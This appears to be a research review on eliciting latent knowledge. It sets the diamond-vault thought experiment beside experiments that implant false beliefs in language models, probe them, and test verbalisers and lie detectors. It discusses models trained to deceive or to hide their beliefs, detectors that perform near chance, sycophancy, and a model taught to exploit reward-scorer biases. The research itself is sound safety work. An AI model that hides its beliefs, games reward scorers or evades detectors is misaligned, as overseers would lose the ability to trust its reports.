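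This method rewards the reporter for reporting what the predictor believes. The real diamond is still in the vault, so the rewarded answer, "no", is false about the world and correct only as a report of the predictor's altered state. A truth reporter with a scale answers "yes" and loses reward. So does the human simulator, because it sees ordinary footage. Operators' labels could never supply a case like this. If the method worked, it would also break the filtering circle, because people would know what the predictor represented without having to ask.

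But the reporter chooses the alteration, and people know only that it has changed something and describes the result as a theft. Suppose it wrongly uses the word "gone" for the part of the predictor's state that represents the lights being off. When asked to insert a theft, it changes that state to represent the lights as off. When questioned later, it finds the lights represented as off and answers "gone". Training rewards this answer even though the predictor has never represented a theft.

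More questions can expose this error. If the predictor also forecasts a street camera's footage, an altered state that represents a theft should lead it to forecast footage of a robber leaving. The forecast is good evidence because it comes from the predictor and not from the reporter's dictionary. But this helps only with thefts that show up on some camera. Demski also recognised that a reporter can avoid relying on a dictionary by leaving itself a note in the predictor's state.

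Attempts to prevent the notes have their own problems. Penalising large changes favours a note, because a real theft changes everything that depends on it, while a note may change only one number. Adding random noise before questioning could erase the note, but the reporter can write it in many places. The noise might even impair the translator more, because the translator has to read the disturbed state, while a note can include a copy of the original. Combining the two methods penalises long notes, but it also penalises the translator if "the diamond is gone" involves thousands of scattered parts of the network. A more promising check is to have a separately trained reporter answer the questions, since it couldn't read the notes unless both reporters had learned the same code.

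Researchers could avoid all this by making the alteration themselves only if they knew which change makes the predictor represent a theft. If they knew that, they would already have much of the translation.

### A predictor that states its own probabilities

The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose needs no separate reporter, because its own probabilities for plain statements are meant to express what it believes. If an operator labels the diamond as gone, the training data would normally record that the operator said the diamond was gone. A separate component, the Explainer, must then propose "the diamond was gone" as a possible explanation of that record, and the predictor assigns it a probability. This trains the predictor on plain statements of fact even when almost all the data record what people have said.

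The ten nights are then evidence to explain, and no answer earns a penalty for differing from the operator's. Training aims at the probability

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where y is the statement in question, x is the context, P_0 is the predictor's starting assumptions and D_n is the data. If fakes turned up on ten of 710 otherwise identical nights, and the starting assumptions carried little weight, the target for "the diamond is there" would be about 98.6 per cent. After another undetected swap the predictor should still give that figure, although the diamond is missing.

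The method therefore targets the belief that the data support, which may differ from the network's own. A predictor that ignored an informative scratch would count as badly trained. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, queries on which the predictor is highly confident but P_n is not become vanishingly rare. If so, more computation would correct the predictor's misjudgments of evidence.

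A network could still represent a theft internally while stating 98.6 per cent. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer's statements feed into the final prediction, so training penalises a chain of reasoning that doesn't support its conclusion. They concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since a network might have representations that no statement in its language expresses. Their safety theorem doesn't depend on a full solution, because it concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. They exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, which would include the loss of one diamond to a good replica.

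### Asking for a better evaluator's verdict

Another approach is to train with flawed evaluators and describe their flaws to the model. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a description of the evaluator to each training example. When people later use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any it was trained with. Theorem 5.1 is less of a problem for this approach because the model is supposed to learn each evaluator's mistakes and connect them with that evaluator's description.

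In one of two small experiments, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, to check one-digit sums. Each prompt included a user's answer and a label for how suggestible the evaluator was. When the user's answer was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for calling it incorrect and a reward that rose with the label from 0.5 to 1.5 for calling it correct. They then tested the model with a label of zero suggestibility, lower than any in training. It approved 21.6 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without labels and 47.6 per cent for one trained with shuffled labels. Its accuracy was 73.8 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for the model without labels and 48.4 per cent for the one with shuffled labels.

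These averages combine six training runs that learned to follow the label with three that stayed sycophantic. The task was also easier than the vault would be. Truthful answers already earned more reward whenever s was below 1, which was half of the training range, so the model had to extend a pattern it had already seen in cases that favored honesty.

The other experiment had no such examples. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, only on politically slanted responses, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it for an unbiased one. It was even-handed on 64.8 per cent of paired prompts, compared with 49.8 per cent when trained without the labels. The model had scored 82.0 per cent before this training, so the labels only reduced the damage from the slanted responses. The grader was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training responses,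 and Harris and colleagues treat the result as indicative only.

In the vault, the labels might be "graded by an onlooker" and "graded by the operator" during training, and "graded by someone who saw everything" afterwards. This targets truth, since someone who saw everything would answer "no" after an undetected swap. But the model has to guess that person's verdict from its own inputs, and its best guess about the verdict of someone who knows the truth is its best guess about the truth:

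Pr_A(E_ideal = y | e) = Pr_A(Y = y | e),

where E_ideal is the all-seeing evaluator's answer. So if the label works as intended and the model relies on its own beliefs, it answers "yes" and passes on its mistake.

The label may not work as intended, because nobody who saw everything ever graded an answer. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might take the description to mean the graders it really had. In the vault it would then give the operator's verdict and miss any trick that no person could have thought of. Both readings earn the same reward on the training nights, so the ambiguity behind Theorem 5.2 returns. Harris and colleagues answer that a model uncertain about its grader has some reason to take the description at face value, and that describing flawed feedback accurately is easier than giving flawless feedback. That is plausible for weaknesses people know they have, such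 as deferring to a confident user, but much less so for the transistor trick, because people can't describe a weakness they don't know about.

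## Experiments on models with false beliefs

It would be easier to judge a reporter if the predictor's mistakes were already known. Researchers can now come close to this by training a false belief into a language model. They know both the truth and the belief they meant to instill, so they can check which one a reading of the model's internal activity matches. A language model predicts text instead of camera footage, but it is otherwise quite a good stand-in for the predictor.

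### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) got the language model Llama 3.3 70B to act as if the standard temperature for baking cakes were 450°F, rather than about 350°F. They had another model write papers, news articles and textbook passages set in a world where 450°F is normal, then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with a persuasive prompt and with direct edits to the model's weights. Their 24 false facts ranged from plausible news (Indonesia withdrawing its application to join BRICS) to absurd claims (gravity following an inverse cube law).

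They measured **belief depth**, meaning how closely an implanted fact resembles one the model learned normally. A deep belief affects the model's work on tasks that depend on it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The model also keeps the belief when someone argues against it, and represents it internally much as it represents real knowledge.

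Only training on documents did well on all of these tests. Prompted models used the claim in their work but often gave it up when a second model argued against it for four turns. Models trained on documents mostly kept the claim, even when they were told that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. Belief in the absurd facts was weaker. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

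Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the network's activity for 200 true and false quiz statements. They then gave the probe new pairs of statements, such as the true statement that cakes bake at 350°F and the false one that they bake at 450°F. They counted a belief as implanted only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false. After document training, the probe usually did so, except for the most absurd claims.

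A reporter built on this probe would tell people that cakes bake at 450°F, which is false. Defenders of belief reporting still want that answer, because the model writes its oven code on that assumption.

The probe gave much the same result for prompted models, even though they dropped the claim under pressure. A probe of this kind can't distinguish a settled belief from one that a short argument would overturn.

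### Whether the network still marks the fact as false

Slocum and colleagues then looked for any linear feature of the network's activity that could identify the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics about which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out.

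These probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. They missed every false fact about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events.

For most of the facts, the model resembles the predictor that records a scratch on the display case and gives it no weight. Something in the model's state separates the falsehood from real knowledge, but the model still acts as if the falsehood were true. The most plausible facts come closer to an undetected swap, though a more complicated probe might still find a difference.

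Slocum and colleagues warn that a difference does not necessarily mean disbelief. Their synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and one probe seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement sounded. The implanted true facts were meant to control for such side effects, but may not have done so fully. As with the scratch, a direct translator should ignore the difference unless the model uses it.

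### False facts in the prompt

Document training requires training a new model for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to produce a single model that adopts whatever fact is placed in a special tag in its prompt. They wrote documents about roughly ten thousand false facts and trained Qwen3-8B on them, putting the relevant fact in the tag before each document. They then tested the model on facts it had not been trained on.

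The main measure is the belief rate, the share of responses that act on the fact without mentioning the tag as its source. The belief rate on simple questions about new facts rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. It followed a similar trend on two public collections of false facts but was lower.

Part of that rise may only reflect a change in whether the model cites the tag. When the original model went along with a fact in the tag, it nearly always named the tag as its source. The measure counts that as a failure, although a person can cite a source and still believe it. Sutradhar and Roger want a model that treats the fact as its own knowledge, so the measure fits their purpose, and they say that by "believes" they mean "behaves as if it believes".

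They therefore also checked the model's internal activity with a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activity in a middle layer favours for the output. They measured how strongly the activity favoured words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" while the model processed an answer based on the fact. The original model's activity strongly favoured these words for false facts in the tag, while the trained model's favoured them no more than when a model recalled something true. A model trained on documents about a single false fact showed the same pattern for that fact, but still registered other false facts as false.

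This is better evidence than the answers alone. It matters most for a later version of the model, which Sutradhar and Roger rewarded directly for following the fact and not mentioning the tag. They acknowledge that a high belief rate after such training is hard to trust, because they had trained on something close to the measure. They had not trained against the lens, but the lens detects words that express doubt, and a network could represent a claim as false without favouring any of those words.

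The beliefs were also shallower than those from document training. When a user asked whether the model was sure and then cited authorities that disagreed, the model retracted its claim more often than a model trained on the single fact did.

### Wrong answers that the model could have corrected

An implanted belief is artificial, but models also make mistakes of their own. A model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer Hillary Clinton, even though it may give the right city when asked separately where Clinton was born. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected wrong answers that the model had the knowledge to correct, as shown by its other answers. They then let the model continue writing to see whether it would take the wrong answer back.

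The models rarely retracted their wrong answers. On questions like the one about politicians, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26 per cent of them, and two other models of similar size retracted 11 and 13 per cent. On questions about the children of celebrities' lesser-known parents, none of the three retracted more than 15 per cent.

When a model gives a wrong answer, it may know the answer is wrong and not say so, or it may believe the answer while writing it. Yang and Jia trained probes on correct and incorrect answers from three unrelated quiz collections, then applied them to the model's activations just after it gave its own answer. The probes were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones but much better at predicting which answers the model would retract.

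They also changed the models' activity along the direction that separates correct from incorrect answers in the quiz data. Pushing the activity towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70 per cent of all their answers, and pushing it towards "correct" brought retractions close to zero. So whatever the probe measures affects what the models do next, which something merely correlated with correctness need not do.

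This result bears on the worry that rewarding true answers will select a reporter that tells the truth rather than one that reports the predictor's beliefs. Yang and Jia's training labels recorded only whether an answer was correct, but where correctness and the model's apparent belief differed, the probe followed the belief. This is probably because a linear probe can do almost no reasoning of its own, so it has to use a judgment the network has already made. A large reporter with access to other evidence might behave quite differently.

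The result also makes the phrase "what the predictor believes" less clear, because the same network has stored one city as Clinton's birthplace and temporarily treats another as correct. The model with the inverse cube law had a similar conflict. An owner deciding about a plan should want to know the judgment behind the forecast for that plan, even if the network would give a better answer to a separate question. That better answer is also useful, and asking for it separately takes little extra effort.

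### Speaking in a role

A model playing Aristotle will assert that the Sun orbits the Earth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the model's internal activity changes to match what it says. They used 15 personas, ten historical figures and five generic types from various periods, and paired each with falsehoods that people of the time accepted. One of Darwin's was that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. The paper puts the probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

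The experiments compared ordinary training on in-character answers with more thorough character training, and with emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly malicious after narrow training. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the falsehood when challenged | Reasoned from it in a later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
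| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable to the others, because it uses different statements. Its probe figure comes from falsehoods that deny historical atrocities or praise their perpetrators.

A model trained only on in-character answers talks like Darwin, but its internal state, as measured by the probe, hardly changes, so a direct translator should report that there is no aether, whatever the character says. The results of character training are harder to interpret. After it, the model defends the falsehoods most of the time, yet its average probe score rises by only an eighth of the distance from false to true. Either the belief is partial or the probe misses much of it, and we can't tell which from these figures.

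### Establishing what a model believes

In their honesty benchmark, Ren and colleagues infer a model's belief from its answers to neutral questions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) object in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt meant to make the model lie may instead change its belief, or that the model may treat the whole scenario as fiction.

Smith and colleagues give examples of both role-play and apparent false belief. In one prompt from the benchmark, the model is a guard who has to tell the President whether any documents are missing. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and professional calm, as if writing a story. Telling models in such scenes to stop playing a role almost always restored their normal identity. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, the new identity was much harder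 to dislodge. Telling it to "pretend you are Qwen" did not have that effect. They conclude that the plain version may have changed what Gemini believed it was. If it did, Gemini was honestly reporting a false belief when it said it was Qwen.

Gemini might instead have been obeying the prompt. Smith and colleagues doubt this because Gemini was also following an instruction when it was told to pretend, yet it dropped the pretence more easily. Their argument is reasonable, but a belief about identity is still only the best available explanation of a pattern of answers.

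It is also hard to tell what a model believes when it has been trained to deceive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveys seven families of such models and finds limited evidence that they hold the beliefs their makers assigned to them. A model trained to call the sky green might believe that it is green, or might only have learned to say so. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One believes that every user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when it translates a user's sentence into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked.

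On these models, three lie detectors that use internal activity or output probabilities had balanced accuracies of 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The same detectors had scored 0.81 to 0.85 when the original models lied on instruction. A detector that read the models' written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had selected the models for having readable beliefs. They acknowledge that the problem is circular, since proving that a model holds a belief it denies already requires a way to detect the lie. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

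Tests of lie detectors also tend to leave out honest mistakes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what it consistently answers, in its usual helpful persona, with no incentive to lie, and discards every question where that answer is wrong. Cooney and colleagues do the same in their test of lying on instruction. This makes sense for studying lies, which requires cases where the model believes the correct answer. But on the remaining questions, a detector of false statements gives the same answers as a detector of statements the model disbelieves, just as the truth reporter and the direct translator agree once the undetected swaps are removed.

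### Models that put another model's activity into words

The nearest thing to a working reporter is a verbaliser, a language model that takes in the internal activity of another model, the target, and describes it in English. A good verbaliser would report the target's mistaken beliefs, including mistakes the verbaliser would not make itself.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that a common test can't show whether a verbaliser's answers come from the target's activity. The test asks for facts such as the currency of a country named in the target's input. A trained verbaliser with access to the target's activity answered 64 per cent correctly on average, and the same kind of model given only the input text also scored 64 per cent.

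They therefore invented people, with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained only the target on their biographies. When the names and attributes were entirely made up, the verbalisers got nothing right. In another version the names were realistic but the attributes were shuffled, so a person's country no longer matched what the name suggested. When the verbaliser read the activity of a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts more often than the shuffled ones. The stereotyped facts were what it would have guessed without the target's activity.

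The results were worse in the reverse test, where Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser on facts about the invented people but did not train the target on them. A faithful verbaliser would have had nothing to report, but this one still gave the "right" answer between 12 and 45 per cent of the time, depending on the attribute.

A verbaliser that behaves like this works out from the activity what the target was reading, then answers from its own knowledge. The human simulator takes the same shortcut with the predicted footage, but imitates a person's knowledge. Such a verbaliser can look very truthful. If the target believed that cakes should be baked at 450°F, the verbaliser would probably answer 350°F, and a test that scored answers for truth would reward it for leaving out the target's mistake.

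More varied training seems to help. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers to answer arbitrary questions, using about a million examples of several kinds. They also used facts about invented people, which they taught only to the target. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without training to about 14 per cent on three open models, and reached 35 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. These oracles had never seen the facts, so some of their correct answers came from the target's own knowledge. It is unclear how much they could have recovered, because the fine-tuned targets answered over 80 per cent of open questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance when the same questions called for yes or no.

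In one informal check on the target's errors, Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle could identify made-up statements from the activity at a single word, though simply prompting a model also did well. The oracle may have failed to report the target's mistaken beliefs here. If the target believed what it had made up, a faithful oracle would report that the target takes the statement to be true. An oracle that flags it as made up is either picking up the target's own doubt or supplying knowledge that the target lacks.

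### Descriptions that have to reconstruct the activity

Natural language autoencoders put a different kind of pressure on the verbaliser. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbaliser V to describe the target's activity h in words, and a reconstructor R to recover the activity from the words alone. Training reduces the average error

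E‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

so no human has to label anything, and no label can carry a human's mistake.

In one case the method seems to have revealed a mistaken belief that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. For one message that got a Russian reply, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The descriptions led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for faulty training examples, and they found the likely cause in examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The descriptions may not have reported a belief about the user, however, since the network might only have been preparing to write Russian.

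In another case, researchers had planted a false belief by training a model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in the systems that score AI answers. They then taught the model to exploit those biases. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, although the data used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. Li and colleagues' objection applies to this apparently faithful report of a false belief, because the verbaliser had started as a copy of the target and so had learned about the study too. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges the same limitation in its own experiments, where the verbaliser and the target share a base model.

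*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested autoencoders on wrong answers more directly. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen3-8B thirty multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the error. A judge then tried to tell from the autoencoder's description whether the mark was the cause. Changes to the method that improved results on most of their other tests did not improve results on this one. They suggest that the model's internal activity may contain little information about what it would have done without the mark.

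That test is about the cause of an error, but a reporter has to convey the error's content, here that the model takes the marked option to be right. Another test uses a model that invents a record because its search tool is broken, and checks whether the descriptions contain phrases like "mock license records". That model apparently registers that the record is fake, so the case resembles a detected swap.

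The reconstruction objective can also fail to penalise a description that leaves out part of a disjunction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) puts this in terms of training, where the objective does not favour one claim over another if both lead to the same reconstruction. Suppose the reconstructor has learned to return the state S for both "there is a diamond" and "there is a diamond or an undetected fake". Both descriptions then have zero error. The verbaliser would probably produce the shorter one, because it first learned to write from ordinary English summaries. So if an autoencoder described S as "a diamond", that would be weak evidence against the disjunctive reading.

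None of these tests pairs a target known to hold a false belief with a verbaliser that holds the correct one, and scores the description by the target's belief. Li and colleagues come close in suggesting questions that the two models answer differently. In the cake example, researchers could train the false belief into either model and leave the other alone. They would then give the target a sentence about baking that mentions no temperature, and ask the verbaliser what temperature the target has in mind.

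| Target believes | Verbaliser believes | Faithful answer | Answer from the verbaliser's own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450°F | 350°F | 450°F | 350°F |
| 350°F | 450°F | 350°F | 450°F |

A verbaliser that passed in both rows would be reporting the target's belief whether or not that belief was true. Passing only in the second row wouldn't show this, because a verbaliser that got true answers from some other source would pass there too.

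### "True, or asserted in the training text"

All of this assumes that a model trained on the cake documents is wrong about cakes. Someone who holds that internal states are never false can describe the same results differently. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that even if language models have beliefs, probes trained in the ways they examined are unlikely to find them, for conceptual as well as practical reasons. Their examples of what a probe may have found instead of truth include being "true and easy to verify online", being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by the scientific community.

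Perhaps the probed state means "true, or asserted in the training text". The documents asserted that cakes bake at 450°F, so on this reading the state was right and the experimenters never implanted a false belief. This meaning also meets Harding's requirement, since the state would be false of a claim that is neither true nor asserted.

Several results count against this version. After document training, the probe classified "cakes bake at 350°F" as false. Under this version, the state should have stayed positive, because the statement is true and the model's original training text must have asserted it many times. Training also implanted the absurd facts less well than the plausible ones, although it used as many documents for each. Yang and Jia's probes often failed to mark the model's own wrong answers as wrong, although many of those answers were probably neither true nor asserted anywhere.

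A sceptic can still argue that the probes detect something vaguer than truth, such as whether a statement "fits the text the model has learned from". Some of the evidence supports this reading rather well. The historical falsehoods that Sturgeon and colleagues used scored 0.43 after training on in-character answers, which had raised their score by only 0.05. If both figures are on the same scale, these falsehoods scored about 0.38 before training, well above the average for false statements. People once wrote them down as true, in coherent prose, so they would fit the text the model learned from. Sturgeon and colleagues allow that the probes may track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear, though they note that the probes generalise well to other kinds of statement.

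The belief-depth tests are also evidence against the vaguer content, the idea that the model learned only what texts say about cakes. Such a model could predict recipes. But Slocum and colleagues' model also wrote code that set an oven to 450°F, which would make little sense if it believed only that documents give that temperature for cakes. The sceptic's best answer is that code is also text. The model may be predicting what a programmer in the world of the documents would write, in which case its output is a correct forecast of text and not an attempt to set an oven.

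### An experiment to separate the readings

To test that answer, researchers need a case where a claim is still asserted while new evidence contradicts it. Suppose a model has learned from documents that cakes bake at 450°F. The researchers then show it records from a test kitchen, with thermometer data and the weight and colour of each cake. In some runs of the experiment, the records show that cakes baked at 450°F come out well, and in others that they burn. A second model learns from documents that assert 350°F and sees the same records. The two readings predict the following for the state that the probe picked out beforehand.

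| Documents | Kitchen records | If the state means "cakes bake at 450°F" | If it means "that is true or asserted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert 450°F | Support 450°F | Present | Present |
| Assert 450°F | Contradict 450°F | Absent | Present |
| Assert 350°F | Support 450°F | Present | Present |
| Assert 350°F | Contradict 450°F | Absent | Absent |

Only the second row distinguishes them. The model should also keep predicting that the publisher's next recipe will list 450°F, which would show that it still represents the documents' claims and has not just forgotten them.

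A further step would borrow from Demski's interventions. In the second row, the researchers switch the state back on and ask for two forecasts: the publisher's next recipe and the next cake from the test kitchen. If the cake forecast changes from burnt to well baked, the state helps predict cakes. If only the recipe forecast changes, the sceptic was right about this state, and a reporter would be wrong to translate it as "cakes bake at 450°F".

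The records might not change the model's false belief, just as no argument changed the false beliefs of some of Slocum and colleagues' models. The state would then stay on in the second row under either reading, because an unchanged false belief would give the same result as a true belief about what the documents assert. So the researchers would first have to show that the model learns from kitchen records about claims that no document has discussed.

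Even a clean result would not rule out that the state has the disjunctive content "cakes bake at 450°F, or nothing the model has seen shows that they don't". If the model uses its evidence well, that content becomes false when the model sees the evidence of burnt cakes, which is also when the state switches off. "A diamond, or something the predictor cannot tell from one" cannot be ruled out for the same reason.
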